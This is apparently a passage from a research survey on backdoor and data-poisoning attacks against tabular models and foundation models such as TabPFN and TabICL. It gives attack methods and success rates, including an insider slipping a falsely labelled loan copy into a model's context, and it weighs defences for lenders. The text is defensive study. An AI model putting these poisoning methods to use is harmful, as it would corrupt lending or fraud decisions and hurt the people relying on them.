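Pleiter and colleagues tested Fine-Pruning on an FT-Transformer trained on CovType, with an out-of-range trigger in one column. They pruned only the feed-forward layers, which process each column separately, because a one-column trigger shouldn't need the attention layers that combine columns. The attack success rate began to fall after they removed about 20% of the neurons, and they had to remove half to disable the backdoor. Pruning and fine-tuning on clean rows together cut the attack success rate from 99.7% to 4.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.4% to 92.1%.

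Tajalli and colleagues pruned up to 90% of the neurons in the same kind of layer and fine-tuned for five passes. Before this repair, CatBack worked on at least 93% of triggered rows in every case. The table gives the attack success rate after the repair, followed by clean accuracy.

| Dataset | Share of rows in the target class | SAINT | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 24% | 84.3%, 87.9% | 25.4%, 85.3% |
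| Bank marketing | 47% | 100%, 86.9% | 23.3%, 80.9% |
| Card fraud | 0.2% | 91.5%, 99.95% | 0.15%, 99.95% |
| HIGGS | 53% | 77.7%, 78.9% | 64.0%, 77.2% |
| CovType | 49% | 65.5%, 90.6% | 98.7%, 79.3% |

The second column matters because the paper's formula for the attack success rate doesn't exclude rows that already belong to the target class. If the test included them, an accurate model that ignored the trigger would still score close to the share in that column. FT-Transformer's results on the census and fraud data match that share almost exactly, so the repair may have fully removed the backdoor there. For the same reason, its 64% on HIGGS is less alarming than it looks. SAINT clearly kept its backdoor on the census, marketing and fraud data.

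The two papers' results differ most on CovType with FT-Transformer, where the attack success rate after repair was 4.2% in one and 98.7% in the other. The difference is probably due in part to the triggers. No clean row contains an out-of-range value, so the network can detect one with separate neurons, which pruning can remove. CatBack can shift every column towards values already associated with the target class, so its backdoor probably relies on neurons that the network also uses for its ordinary task.

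The repairs differed too. Pleiter and colleagues pruned until the backdoor stopped working, which requires knowing the trigger, and then fine-tuned until the network stopped improving. In the CatBack test, the network had not recovered from the pruning after five passes of fine-tuning, and clean accuracy was still about 17 points below normal. Tajalli and colleagues suggest another explanation, that harder datasets spread the task over more neurons. No experiment has varied the trigger and the repair separately, so the cause remains uncertain.

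Tajalli and colleagues also tested what happens when the data change and the owner retrains the model. They altered a quarter of the columns, replacing categories with the rarest one and shifting and stretching the numbers. They made these changes in all the test rows and a quarter of the training rows, then trained new models. For TabNet, the attack success rate fell from 97% to 19% on the census data and from nearly 100% to 24% on CovType. For SAINT, it was still 99% on the census data and 92% on CovType.

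Scheduled retraining has been suggested as a possible defence, but the result depends heavily on the network, and a lender can't choose when or how its borrowers change. If the poisoned rows stay in the table, the model can also learn the trigger again each time it is retrained.

Most of these defence results don't apply to a lender that uses gradient-boosted trees. Both papers report attacks on XGBoost, but they test Spectral Signatures, Neural Cleanse, Beatrix and Fine-Pruning only on neural networks. XGBoost has no activations to inspect or neurons to prune. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues also tested Selective Amnesia only on a neural network, because fine-tuning has no clear equivalent for trees. This repair makes a network forget its task by training it on random labels, then retrains it on clean data. With a clean set equal to 5% of the training data, it reduced the attack success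 rate only from about 65% to 30%.

Removing a backdoor from a tree model is much easier if the defender knows which rows are poisoned. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025) describes a way to add rows to a trained model, or delete them from it, without retraining. Adding poisoned rows to a clean model raised the attack success rate to 100%, and deleting the same rows brought the rate back to the clean model's level.

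### Missing values as a trigger

A trigger can work without changing any value that the model reads as a measurement. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) used the pattern of empty cells in hospital records as the trigger. The models predicted whether a patient would die, using 17 measurements, such as blood pressure, from the first 48 hours in intensive care. Staff can't record everything in an emergency, so on average 57% of the cells are empty. Before training, the software fills each gap with the last recorded value or a standard one, and adds a mask that marks which cells were measured. The mask makes the models more accurate, but it also lets them learn a trigger that an attacker has placed in the pattern of empty cells.

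The attacker deletes some entries in a patient's record and fills in others until the pattern of missing values (the mask) matches a chosen one, then changes the patient's label. A random mask would look odd next to real ones, so Joe and colleagues trained a neural network on real masks to generate a realistic one. With a linear model, the attack worked on 98% of triggered records at a poison rate of 0.4%. An earlier attack that altered the measurements themselves needed a poison rate of 3% to match that success rate.

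Joe and colleagues did not test any automated defence against the attack. They checked only whether the masks looked realistic and whether the models still performed well on clean records. They found that 45% of pairs of one generated and one real mask were more similar than the median pair of real masks. A person looking through the records might therefore notice nothing, but the test doesn't show whether a filter would detect that many records share the same mask.

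Performance on clean records hardly changed at a 2% poison rate. At 5% it fell noticeably in attacks that relabelled deaths as survivals, because deaths made up only 13.5% of the training data and the attacker had relabelled more than a third of them. The lender's defaults are about as rare, so an attacker who relabelled a large share of them as "repaid" would also lower performance on clean records.

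At the lender, the trigger could be four specific optional fields left blank. Each blank would look ordinary, and a range check would find nothing wrong. Joe and colleagues note that the attack is difficult against models that don't learn from the mask, so the lender could drop the mask columns and accept some loss of accuracy. That may not be enough for gradient-boosted trees such as XGBoost, which can accept empty cells and learn which way to send them at each split. For these models, the lender would also have to fill the gaps before training.

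## Poisoning tables that a model reads at prediction time

The attacks on tables described so far take effect when someone trains a model on the poisoned rows. A tabular foundation model doesn't need to be trained on the lender's data. Its developer trains it once, mostly on synthetic tables. The lender then gives it past loans with their outcomes, called the context, together with a new application, and the model predicts the application's label without changing its parameters. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report from Prior Labs, the company behind the TabPFN models, tabular foundation models have overtaken gradient-boosted trees on standard benchmarks of small and medium-sized tables.

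A poisoned row in the context can change the next prediction, and the attacker can delete the row afterwards. A lender that checked its data only at fixed intervals, as it would before training, might never see the row.

### How TabPFN and TabICL predict

TabICL is an open model from the French research institute Inria. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues trained its current version on about 35 million synthetic tables (*TabICLv2*, 2026). TabICL and recent versions of TabPFN start in much the same way. They turn the values in each column into vectors that reflect the column's distribution, then compress each row into a single vector. For context rows, this vector also carries the label. Further layers update each row's vector using the context rows most relevant to it, a mechanism called attention.

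The last step differs. TabPFN takes a weighted vote over the context labels:

p = Σ α_n · y_n

Here p is the predicted probability of "repaid", and y_n is 1 if context row n has that label and 0 if it doesn't. The weight α_n depends on how well row n matches the application inside the model, and the weights sum to 1.

TabICL passes the application's vector to a small neural network that outputs the class. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, found that a simpler rule is nearly as accurate. The rule averages the vectors of each class and chooses the class whose average is nearest to the application's vector. Over 49 datasets, it was 85.4% accurate, compared with 86.4% for TabICL.

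### One copy with the wrong label

With very little effort, an employee who records loan outcomes and wants a loan for a cousin could enter the cousin's application as a past loan marked "repaid" and then submit the real application. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) tested this attack on TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3.5 by replacing one to five random context rows with exact copies of the target row, all with the wrong label.

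The tests used 30 public datasets with two classes and only numerical columns, chosen because both models did well on them. The contexts had between 432 and 2,400 rows. Alparslan counted only target rows that a model classified correctly without poison, about 1,300 for each model. For comparison, he trained three conventional models from scratch on each poisoned context. The table gives the average share of correct predictions that the copies flipped.

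| Model | One copy | Two copies | Three copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | 53% | 79% | 94% | 99% |
| TabPFN | 65% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Random forest | 98.7% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| CatBoost | 52% | 80% | 93% | 99% |
| Logistic regression | 1.8% | 3% | 5% | 9% |

To check that the wrong label caused the flips, Alparslan repeated every test with correctly labelled copies. Those copies flipped only one prediction in the whole study. Adding a single correctly labelled copy also corrected 79% of TabICL's wrong predictions and 84% of TabPFN's.

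The model's performance on other rows did not reveal the attack. Alparslan measured performance by AUC, which is 1 if a model ranks every member of one class above every member of the other and 0.5 if it guesses at random. On average, the attack changed the AUC on the remaining test rows by at most 0.001.

Results varied widely between datasets. On the "credit" dataset, one poisoned copy flipped only 3% of TabICL's predictions and 15% of TabPFN's, but four copies flipped at least 98% for both. None of the 17 target rows that already had a correctly labelled duplicate in the context flipped after one poisoned copy was added. The lender's table of 100,000 loans is also far larger than these contexts, and more genuine neighbours might weaken the effect of a single poisoned copy.

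### Why trained models flip too

One poisoned copy of a target row usually changes the random forest's prediction because of how the forest grows its trees. Each tree learns from a random sample of the rows, drawn with replacement, and any given row has about a 63% chance of being included. The tree splits its sample until every leaf contains a single class. If the sample includes the poisoned copy, the target lands in the same leaf and gets the copy's label. On average, about 63 of the 100 trees therefore vote for the wrong class, and the wrong votes are nearly always a majority. The 16 target rows that were still classified correctly after one copy was added all had a genuine duplicate, which prevents such a pure leaf.

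Logistic regression fits one set of weights to the whole table, so one row hardly changes them. It was also the least accurate of the five models, with an average AUC of 0.885 without poison, against 0.958 for TabICL and 0.962 for TabPFN. CatBoost's predictions flipped about as often as TabICL's, but largely on different datasets. The results don't show which type of model is safer in general, because Alparslan chose the datasets for the foundation models' performance, but they do show that switching back to tree-based models wouldn't protect a lender from this attack.

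### What the copy does inside the two models

In TabPFN, the copy usually gets more weight than any other row, but one copy rarely has enough to change the prediction by itself. Among the predictions that flipped after one copy was added, the copy received 31% of the weight on average. Genuine rows with the same label as the copy had held 11% before the attack. If they had stayed at 11%, that label would have had 42% in total and lost, but their share rose to 45%. In the cousin's case, one false "repaid" would make the model give more weight to other loans that really were repaid. When three copies were added, they held 72% of the weight between them.

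In *The Standardization Trap*, Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan (2026) found a similar effect in five public models that predict numbers. Changing one context label changed how strongly other labels influenced the prediction. The effect was much weaker in untrained networks with the same design, so the models evidently learn it.

In TabICL, the copy turns the target's vector towards the wrong class. Alparslan measured the cosine similarity between the target's vectors with and without poison, which is 1 when they point the same way. For targets whose predictions flipped, it fell to 0.78 after one copy and 0.51 after five. The class averages barely moved, because the copy is only one row among hundreds. Before the attack, about one of a target's 25 nearest genuine rows had the wrong label. For flipped targets, one copy raised that to about 21. These measurements describe what happens when a prediction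 flips, but Alparslan did not alter anything inside the models to test the cause.

### Corrupting the whole context

False labels do much less harm when the attacker doesn't aim them at one row. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) describes a test in which TabPFN's AUC did not fall even when 35% of the labels were flipped at random.

Biloš and colleagues tried more deliberate corruption on 24 datasets, with older versions of TabPFN. Planting wrong labels at the centre of a class changed average accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. Flipping the labels of the rows that lie closest, on average, to all the others lowered TabPFN's accuracy by 3.7 points and TabICL's by 3.3. Both lost more accuracy than a conventional neural network trained on the same corrupted rows, which suggests that the way they compare rows makes them more vulnerable to this attack.

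Replacing every value with its rank within its column lowered accuracy more, by 8.0 and 10.1 points. An attacker could do this only by controlling the software that prepares the table, and the lender could notice the drop in accuracy. Alparslan's attack needs one row and leaves accuracy almost unchanged.

### A trigger in the context

An exact copy of an application helps only that application. An attacker can help any applicant who knows a trigger by planting a backdoor in the context. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) did this in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* with two datasets of network traffic labelled benign or malicious. They put a trigger in 10 of 2,000 context rows, labelled those rows benign, and added the same trigger to malicious test rows.

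| Model | Attack success rate, CIC-IDS2017 data | Attack success rate, N-BaIoT data |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 95.9% | 100% |
| TabICL | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The trigger set the chosen columns to ten standard deviations above their average, so a simple range check would find it. The results don't show whether ten rows would be enough if the trigger were a combination of ordinary values, such as $7,350 over 42 months for home repairs.

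Nassiri and colleagues trained XGBoost on the clean version of the rows, so its attack success rate of zero at every poison rate shows only that the trigger by itself does not fool a clean XGBoost model. When Pleiter and colleagues and Tajalli and colleagues poisoned XGBoost's training data, the backdoors worked.

Nassiri and colleagues also tested an attacker who can't write or alter anything and can only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows enter the context. This attacker favours rows that lie close to the opposite class, scoring row i by

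d_i = min ‖x_i − x_j‖ over all rows j of the other class

and picking the rows with the lowest scores. Even when such rows filled 20% of the context, accuracy showed no systematic fall, either overall or on the tenth of test rows nearest the opposite class.

Nassiri and colleagues limit this finding to the one selection rule they tried. The datasets were also very easy, with all three models more than 99% accurate, so a modest loss of information might not show. The test measured average accuracy, which Alparslan's attack also leaves intact, so it provides no evidence about an attacker who selects genuine rows to sway the prediction for one application.

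### Live and frozen contexts

The importance of timing depends on how the lender supplies the context. With a frozen context, the lender fixes the rows once and reuses them. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a version in which the model processes the context once, stores the results, and then scores each new row in less than a second. Poison that arrives after the rows are fixed has no effect until the lender rebuilds the context. The lender can filter a frozen context in advance, much as it would a training set.

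A live context comes from a table that people are still writing to. Google Research's *Introducing TabFM* announces a foundation model that runs inside BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Google Cloud's *The AI.PREDICT function* explains that a user names a table of labelled rows and a table of rows to predict in the same command. If the lender runs that command on its working loan table, the labelled rows the model reads will include a false row entered a minute earlier.

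Some systems retrieve only the rows most similar to each application, to keep the context small. Alparslan points out that an exact copy of the application is then certain to be selected. There would also be fewer genuine rows to offset its influence, although these would be the most similar ones. He did not measure which effect is stronger.

### Access and records

Alparslan recommends three defences, the first of which is to restrict write access. Anyone who can write to the source table can steer the model, so staff who don't record loan outcomes should only be able to read it. The same restriction should cover the software that selects rows for the context. Access rules won't stop the employee in the cousin's case, whose job is to enter outcomes.

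The second defence is to save the context the model used for each prediction and where that context came from. Without this record, an attacker can delete the false row and leave the lender unable to reproduce its own decision. The record can also deter insiders, who know that a false row will remain in it.

A saved context may contain thousands of rows, and an investigator needs to know which ones mattered. Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026), in *TICDA*, estimate this without rerunning the model once for every row. They take the vectors the model computes for the context rows and fit a simple linear model that predicts the labels from them. To look for wrong labels, they give each row the score

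T_i = h_i · ‖r_i‖²

where r_i is the gap between the linear model's prediction and the row's label, and h_i measures how strongly the row affects its own prediction. A high score means that the other rows don't support the label. Scoring a context took less than three seconds on average. When Benihaddadene and colleagues corrupted 20% of the labels, a wrong label scored higher than a correct one 88% to 89% of the time.

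Those errors were random, and a targeted attacker may do better. Three copies of the cousin's application all support the same false label, so each could get a lower score. A second score estimates how much a context row helped or harmed a chosen prediction, but calculating it requires the true answer. A lender may not have that answer for years, so this score is more useful for an investigation than for screening applications.

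### Checking each application against the context

The third defence runs a check just before each prediction. Alparslan's version searches the context for rows whose features exactly match those of the new application. It needs no model or threshold, and it is guaranteed to find every copy in his experiments because the copies' features match exactly.

It also flags legitimate duplicates. Without an attack, it flagged an average of 2% of test rows. The rate was practically zero on 19 of the 30 datasets, but reached 9% on a spam dataset, 19% on wine and 29% on mammography. At 2%, the lender would have to review 400 of 20,000 applications. The credit dataset produced no false alarms in 3,000 queries, but its context had only 2,400 rows, which offer far fewer chances of a match than the lender's 100,000.

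Reacting only to duplicates with conflicting labels would halve the average false alarm rate to 1%, but it would not remove any of the false alarms on the mammography data. It would also miss most attacks, because the false copy is usually the only duplicate and so has no other label to conflict with. The lender could instead repeat the prediction without the matching rows and refer the application to a person only if the answer changes.

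An attacker can get past a check for exact copies by changing the copy's income by one dollar. Alparslan did not test near copies, but a change that small probably makes little difference to either model. The lender could also search for close matches, but it would have to choose a threshold and would flag more genuine borrowers who happen to be alike.

Alparslan mentions two variants that would be harder to find. One is a row whose columns look different from the target's but whose vector inside the model is close to the target's. The other is a row that the attacker builds using the model's gradients. The second requires knowledge of the model, but anyone can download TabICL or TabPFN-3.5. Nassiri and colleagues' triggered rows would also escape detection, since they match the input only in the trigger columns.

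Voting among models could limit the damage from poisoned rows that checks miss. *TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) splits the context among several copies of TabPFN so that each row reaches only one. The copies vote, with some added noise, on labels for invented rows, and those rows become the context for all later predictions. The method is meant to protect privacy, because an outsider can otherwise learn whether a record is in the context by counting how many mislabelled copies of that record must be added to flip its prediction.

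The split uses the same idea as Deep Partition Aggregation, where one added row can change at most one vote. A lender could calculate the same certificates without training hundreds of models if it kept the split fixed, added no randomness and let the copies vote directly on each application. It would have to run the model once per part for every application. Wahdany and colleagues did not test poisoning. With the weaker of two privacy settings, their method reduced balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, from 76.7% to 71.2%.

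## Which defences a business can run on its own tables

A lender that trains gradient-boosted trees on its own loan table can inspect the data, change the training and retrain whenever it likes. But many of the defences described so far need activations, gradients or more than two classes, so the lender must first check what each one requires.

### What each family needs

A dash in the third column means that none of the papers discussed so far tried the method on tables.

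| Defence | What it needs | Tests on tables | With gradient-boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on the columns, such as Isolation Forest | A cut-off for how unusual a row may be | Worked against a simple trigger, near chance or worse against disguised ones | Runs unchanged |
| Label checks, such as Confident Learning | Models trained on other parts of the table | Wrong labels only, no triggers | Runs unchanged |
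| Reject on negative impact | Many retrainings, a trusted validation set | Unreliable for regression | Runs unchanged, but misses backdoors |
| Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE | Activations, retraining; for the last two, the poison rate | Spectral Signatures on neural networks, mixed results | Could use leaf positions; untested |
| SCAn, Beatrix | Activations, a trusted set, more than two classes | Beatrix on neural networks, failed | Not in their standard form |
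| TRIM | Each row's error, the number of poisoned rows, repeated retraining | Linear regression, overall error only | Could be adapted, but would tend to keep triggered rows |
| SEVER | Parameter gradients, the poison rate, retraining | Spam data with a linear model | Cannot apply |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning, decoupled training | Control of gradient-based training | – | Cannot apply as designed |
| Defensive second backdoor (PDB) | A trusted set, control of training and of every input | – | Could use an extra column; weak with two classes |
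| Votes over separate parts | The right to train many models | Random forests, random poison only | Runs unchanged |
| Neural Cleanse | Input gradients, a trusted set, more than two classes | Neural networks, failed | Cannot apply |
| Column-by-column trigger search | Predictions and some ordinary rows | Neural networks, many false leads | Runs unchanged |
| STRIP | Predictions and some clean inputs | – | Could swap columns instead of blending |
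| Pruning, fine-tuning, distillation | Neurons, gradients, a trusted set | Pruning on neural networks, mixed results | Cannot apply; delete rows and retrain |

Few researchers have designed defences for decision trees. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (2024), which presents attacks on tree ensembles, found no robust-training method made for them and only one study that tested a defence on them. That study covered random forests with randomly flipped labels. SecureLearn cleans the data and then trains the model on deliberately altered inputs. Paracha (2026) tested it on random forests, single trees and two other types of model. Accuracy stayed above 90%, but a backdoored model can also have high accuracy.

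The activation searches look like the best candidates to adapt to tree models. Every loan ends up in one leaf of each tree, so a model with 500 trees gives it 500 leaf positions. The leaf numbers are only labels, so arithmetic on them is meaningless, but each leaf also adds an amount to the loan's score, and the lender could run Spectral Signatures on those 500 amounts. Triggered rows might stand out because a few trees push their scores strongly towards "repaid" while the others push them towards "defaulted". Neither *Tabdoor* nor *CatBack* tests this. On neural networks, Pleiter and colleagues found that an attacker who knew about Spectral Signatures could get past it in most cases, and the same may be true of a version for trees.

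SEVER is harder to adapt, even though boosting also uses gradients. With two classes, each row's gradient is a single number, the predicted probability minus the label. SEVER's score would therefore work like a loss filter, with the same weakness once the model has learned the trigger.

Lenders often look at a ranking of the most influential columns, but this wouldn't reveal the backdoor either. Pleiter and colleagues ranked columns using five types of model, four of them based on trees, and the ranking hardly changed after poisoning.

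### Rare classes and the card-fraud data

A widely used public table of card payments has 284,807 rows, of which 492 (0.17%) are frauds. If a bank deletes the 3% most unusual rows, it removes about 8,500 payments, about 17 times the number of frauds. Frauds are unusual too, which is why banks use similar methods to find them. If the bank deleted half the frauds this way, the model would have 246 left to learn from, while the table would still have more than 97% of its legitimate payments.

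If the bank deleted 3% of each class separately, it would lose only 15 frauds. It could also filter only the payments labelled legitimate, since an attacker who wants frauds to pass will put the poison there. This filter would still delete honest payments that look like frauds, such as a customer's first purchase abroad, and the model may then block more of them.

Defences that take the poison rate as a setting can do worse. Suppose an attacker adds 100 triggered payments labelled legitimate, or 0.035% of the table. If the bank gives Spectral Signatures the correct number of poisoned rows, the defence deletes 150 rows labelled legitimate and 150 labelled fraud, which is 30% of the frauds. SEVER would delete about 20% of the table, or 58,000 payments, to remove the 100 poisoned ones.

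Splitting the table has a similar drawback. With 250 parts, each part has two frauds on average, and about 35 parts have none, so the models trained on those would always vote "legitimate". With ten parts, each model trains on about 49 frauds, but ten votes can certify a prediction against at most five changes.

A model that labels every payment legitimate is 99.83% accurate, so the bank should track the share of frauds caught and the share of legitimate payments blocked, rather than accuracy. The attack success rate is hard to measure with so few frauds. If the bank holds back a fifth of the table for testing, it has about 98 frauds to put the trigger on, so a measured rate of 50% could be off by ten points in either direction.

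### Ordinary data that look like poison

Cardholders may take weeks to report a fraud, so some recent frauds in the table still have the label "legitimate". A label check can't distinguish these from frauds that an attacker has relabelled. Loan defaults take even longer to appear. If a lender labels every loan that hasn't defaulted so far as "repaid", a product it launched eight months ago will appear to have almost no bad borrowers. The lender should judge every loan over the same length of time from its start and leave out loans that haven't yet run that long.

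Disputes change labels too. Staff may correct a loan's label from "default" to "repaid" after a borrower proves that a payment went missing. This correction looks the same in the database as an attacker's edit unless staff record the reason.

Honest rows can also form sudden groups. A new product or branch brings in thousands of similar loans. If a branch's software stops sending the employer's name, many rows will be missing a value that every earlier row had, and a missing-value trigger like Joe and colleagues' would look the same. Honest applicants could even produce the trigger themselves if a price-comparison site suggested $7,350 over 42 months to everyone who wants to repair a roof.

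So when rows are odd or alike, the lender should check them against something the applicant doesn't control, which for a loan is mainly the payment ledger, before deciding whether to delete them.

### Records of origin and write access

The lender should store with each row its source, who entered it, and the date and reason for every later change. These records let the lender test rows in groups. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, a 2017 paper by Baracaldo and colleagues, proposes grouping the training data by source and comparing the model's performance with and without each group. The poisoned rows in a group have a larger combined effect than a single row does, and the defender retrains once per group instead of once per row. The method can also work without trusted data. With 40 sources, the lender would train about 40 extra models, compared with some 500,000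 for reject on negative impact.

Performance is still a poor sign of a backdoor, so the lender would do better to apply Chen and colleagues' test for suspicious clusters to its data sources. It would train a model without one source, then use that model to classify the source's rows.

Suppose one broker supplied 5,000 loans, including the 1,000 poisoned ones, which are all labelled "repaid". About 3,400 of the 4,000 honest loans are also labelled "repaid". At the error rates given earlier, the model predicts a different label for about 120 of those honest loans and about 600 of the poisoned ones. Together these are 720 of the broker's 4,400 "repaid" labels, or 16%, compared with 3.5% for an honest source. The share would also be high for a broker whose customers look risky but usually repay, so the lender should check the labels of any source with a high share.

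The method needs reliable records of where the data came from, and Baracaldo (2018) recommends it only where the dataset has a trusted provenance feature. An attacker who can forge the source, or who spreads the poison over many sources, can avoid the test.

Limits on who can write to the table prevent some attacks. O'Reilly's *Red-Teaming XGBoost*, a book chapter, treats data poisoning and backdoors in XGBoost models as insider attacks, in which someone deliberately changes the firm's own modelling pipeline. The lender can require a second person to approve any change from "defaulted" to "repaid", and stop staff who grant loans from recording their outcomes. Ordinary security reasoning supports these limits, but no experiment has measured how many poisoning attacks they prevent. They do not protect against false rows in a table the lender buys, or false data that customers supply about themselves.

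### Labels checked against the ledger

A random check of labels takes little work and can reveal a large dirty-label attack. If the lender picks 300 loans labelled "repaid" and compares them with the payment ledger, it has a 97% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000 false labels. With only 100 false labels, the chance drops to about 30%, and the lender would have to check 3,000 loans to get back to 97%.

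The loans that pass the check can serve as a trusted set. Any that fail can help find the other poisoned rows, as a few confirmed ones do in Han and colleagues' SAGE. The lender should add checked defaults to the trusted set, because a random sample contains few of them. Adding checked fraud cases is essential for the card-fraud data, because a random sample of 300 payments would probably contain none.

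The lender can also check labels to which a model assigns a low probability, but there may be too many of them in loan data. XGBoost was 67% accurate in Pleiter and colleagues' tests on Lending Club data, so checking every label that disagreed with the model would mean checking about a third of the table, or some 190,000 loans. It makes more sense to check a fixed number of loans per source and concentrate on sources where labels disagree with the model unusually often.

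No label check finds a clean-label attack, or one by somebody who can also alter the ledger.

### Rare combinations with one-sided outcomes

A simple count can find the trigger in the lender's data, because 1,000 loans share an amount, a term and a purpose, and none of them defaulted. The lender can list every combination of values in two or three columns and look for groups with almost no defaults. It should treat an empty cell as a value so that the search also covers patterns of missing data.

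Small groups produce too many false alarms. About 14% of the lender's loans default, so the chance that 50 unrelated loans were all repaid is 0.86⁵⁰, or about 1 in 1,900. But 20 columns make 1,140 sets of three, and dividing the table by each set could produce as many as 2.3 million groups of 50. About 1,200 of those would have no defaults by chance alone. For a group of 200, the chance of no defaults is less than one in a trillion.

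Some large groups have no defaults because their borrowers are rich and careful. To rule those out, the lender can train a second model without the three columns and add up the default probabilities it gives to the loans in each group. The total would be close to zero for careful borrowers, but probably several hundred for the 1,000 poisoned loans, even though the table records no defaults among them.

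This search would miss any trigger that appears in too few rows to stand out, as well as CatBack triggers, whose values differ from row to row. In the closest published test, Pleiter and colleagues searched trained networks column by column and got many false positives.

They also compare trigger values by setting the three most important columns to their minimum, maximum, mean, median or most common values. The minimum worked best. In all but one case, it reached an attack success rate near 100% with at most 0.4% of the data poisoned. The most common values needed up to 3% in most cases. The lender should therefore look first at combinations of extreme but permitted values.

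### Limits on what trees learn from a few rows

Two ordinary XGBoost settings limit how much a small group of rows can teach the model. With two classes, the value of a leaf, before XGBoost scales it by the step size, is

v = −G / (H + λ)

where G is the sum of p − y over the rows in the leaf, H is the sum of p(1 − p), p is the current predicted probability of "repaid" and y is 1 for a row with that label and 0 otherwise. The setting λ is called L2 regularisation, and the O'Reilly chapter tests a large value of it as a countermeasure.

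Suppose a leaf holds only poisoned rows, and the model currently gives each a 40% chance of repaying.

| Poisoned rows in the leaf | Leaf value with λ = 1 | Leaf value with λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.49 | 1.76 |
| 20 | 2.07 | 0.11 |

The larger λ shrinks the contribution of a 20-row leaf to the prediction almost to zero, but reduces that of a 1,000-row leaf by less than a third. Later trees can make up some of this reduction because they correct the remaining error.

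XGBoost can also reject any split that would create a leaf with H below a set minimum. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, a minimum of 50 rules out leaves with fewer than 200 rows. That would stop any group of 100 rows from getting its own leaf, whether the rows carry a trigger or are legitimate. The same minimum would ruin a model trained on the card-fraud data. If training starts from the overall fraud rate, each payment adds only 0.0017 to H in the first tree, so a leaf would need about 29,000 payments.

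### Votes among models trained on separate parts

Deep Partition Aggregation runs on boosted trees without changes. *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (2022) takes a related approach, using an ensemble of random forests to protect against random changes to labels and features. It also cites earlier findings that random forests resist poisoning better than other models. Those findings may not extend to targeted attacks, since in Alparslan's tests one false copy of a row was nearly always enough to flip a random forest's prediction.

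The usual certificates cover too few poisoned rows to help against a broker who writes 1,000 rows. The lender can make the certificate count sources instead of rows by putting all the rows from one source in the same part of the training data. A broker's rows then reach only one model and change at most one vote, however many of them are poisoned. When 25 models vote 17 to 8, the result is safe even if four sources are entirely poisoned.

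This certificate also depends on accurate records of where each loan came from. It needs many sources of reasonable size, so a lender that gets most of its loans from one broker gains little from it. Each model learns only from one source's customers, so the vote may be less accurate than a single model trained on all the data.

### Retraining on a schedule

Retraining on a table that still holds the poison is an unreliable defence, as Tajalli and colleagues' test with changed data showed. Baracaldo warns that frequent retraining increases the risk, and every new training run gives an attacker another chance to add rows.

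A retraining schedule is still useful if the lender keeps a copy of the table and model from each run. The lender can take the records of known defaulters, change them all to the same suspicious combination of amount, term and purpose, and run both the old and the new model on them. If last quarter's model approves 40% and the new one approves 95%, the lender can check the rows added in between, delete the false ones and retrain. The comparison misses any backdoor that both models contain, and any triggered by a combination that nobody thinks to try.

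### Tree models in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is an open-source Python library for attacking and defending machine-learning models. It supports XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and scikit-learn and handles tables as well as images, but several of its poisoning defences work only with neural networks.

| Defence in ART | Models it accepts | Usefulness for trees |
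|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | Neural networks | None |
| Spectral Signatures | Neural networks | None |
| Deep Partition Aggregation | Neural networks | None, but easy to write for trees |
| Reject on negative impact | Any classifier | Runs if ART can retrain the model |
| Grouping by source | Any classifier | Runs if ART can retrain the model |
| Neural Cleanse | Any classifier according to its interface, but it returns a Keras neural network | None |
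| STRIP | Any classifier | Accepts trees, but blending suits images |

The four filters are in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) module *art.defences.detector.poison*, and Neural Cleanse and STRIP are in *art.defences.transformer.poisoning*. ART puts each model in a wrapper, and the two filters that accept any classifier have to retrain the model through that wrapper. The wrappers for trees in *art.estimators.classification.scikitlearn* allow retraining. A lender that uses XGBoost should check whether ART's XGBoost wrapper does too. ART's wrapper for black-box models doesn't, so neither filter can test a scoring service that the lender can only query for predictions.

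The default settings also need attention. Both filters measure performance by accuracy by default, but on the card-fraud data, poison that made the model miss every fraud would lower accuracy by at most 0.17 percentage points. Spectral Signatures assumes by default that 33% of the data is poisoned and flags 1.5 times that share, so a lender that used it on a neural network without changing the settings would flag about half its table.

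A lender that writes its own version of Deep Partition Aggregation should count the models' votes rather than add up their probabilities, because the certificate holds only for votes. Adversarial Robustness Toolbox supports both methods.

### Practitioners, NIST guidance and the AI Act

Few firms seem to have had such measures in place when researchers asked. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The organisations worried about poisoning more than any other attack. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023) and found that firms had more defences if they had already faced threats or expected to become a target. A lender that has never noticed an attack may therefore have few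 defences, even though a working backdoor is hard to notice.

Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners for a later paper, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (2024), and concluded that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they would in practice. The lender therefore has reason to list who can write to its table before it picks a defence.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) voluntary 2025 guide to attacks and mitigations, describes targeted poisoning as notoriously hard to defend against. It suggests keeping records of a dataset's origin and checking its integrity. It also notes that most backdoor mitigations were made for image classifiers and fixed triggers.

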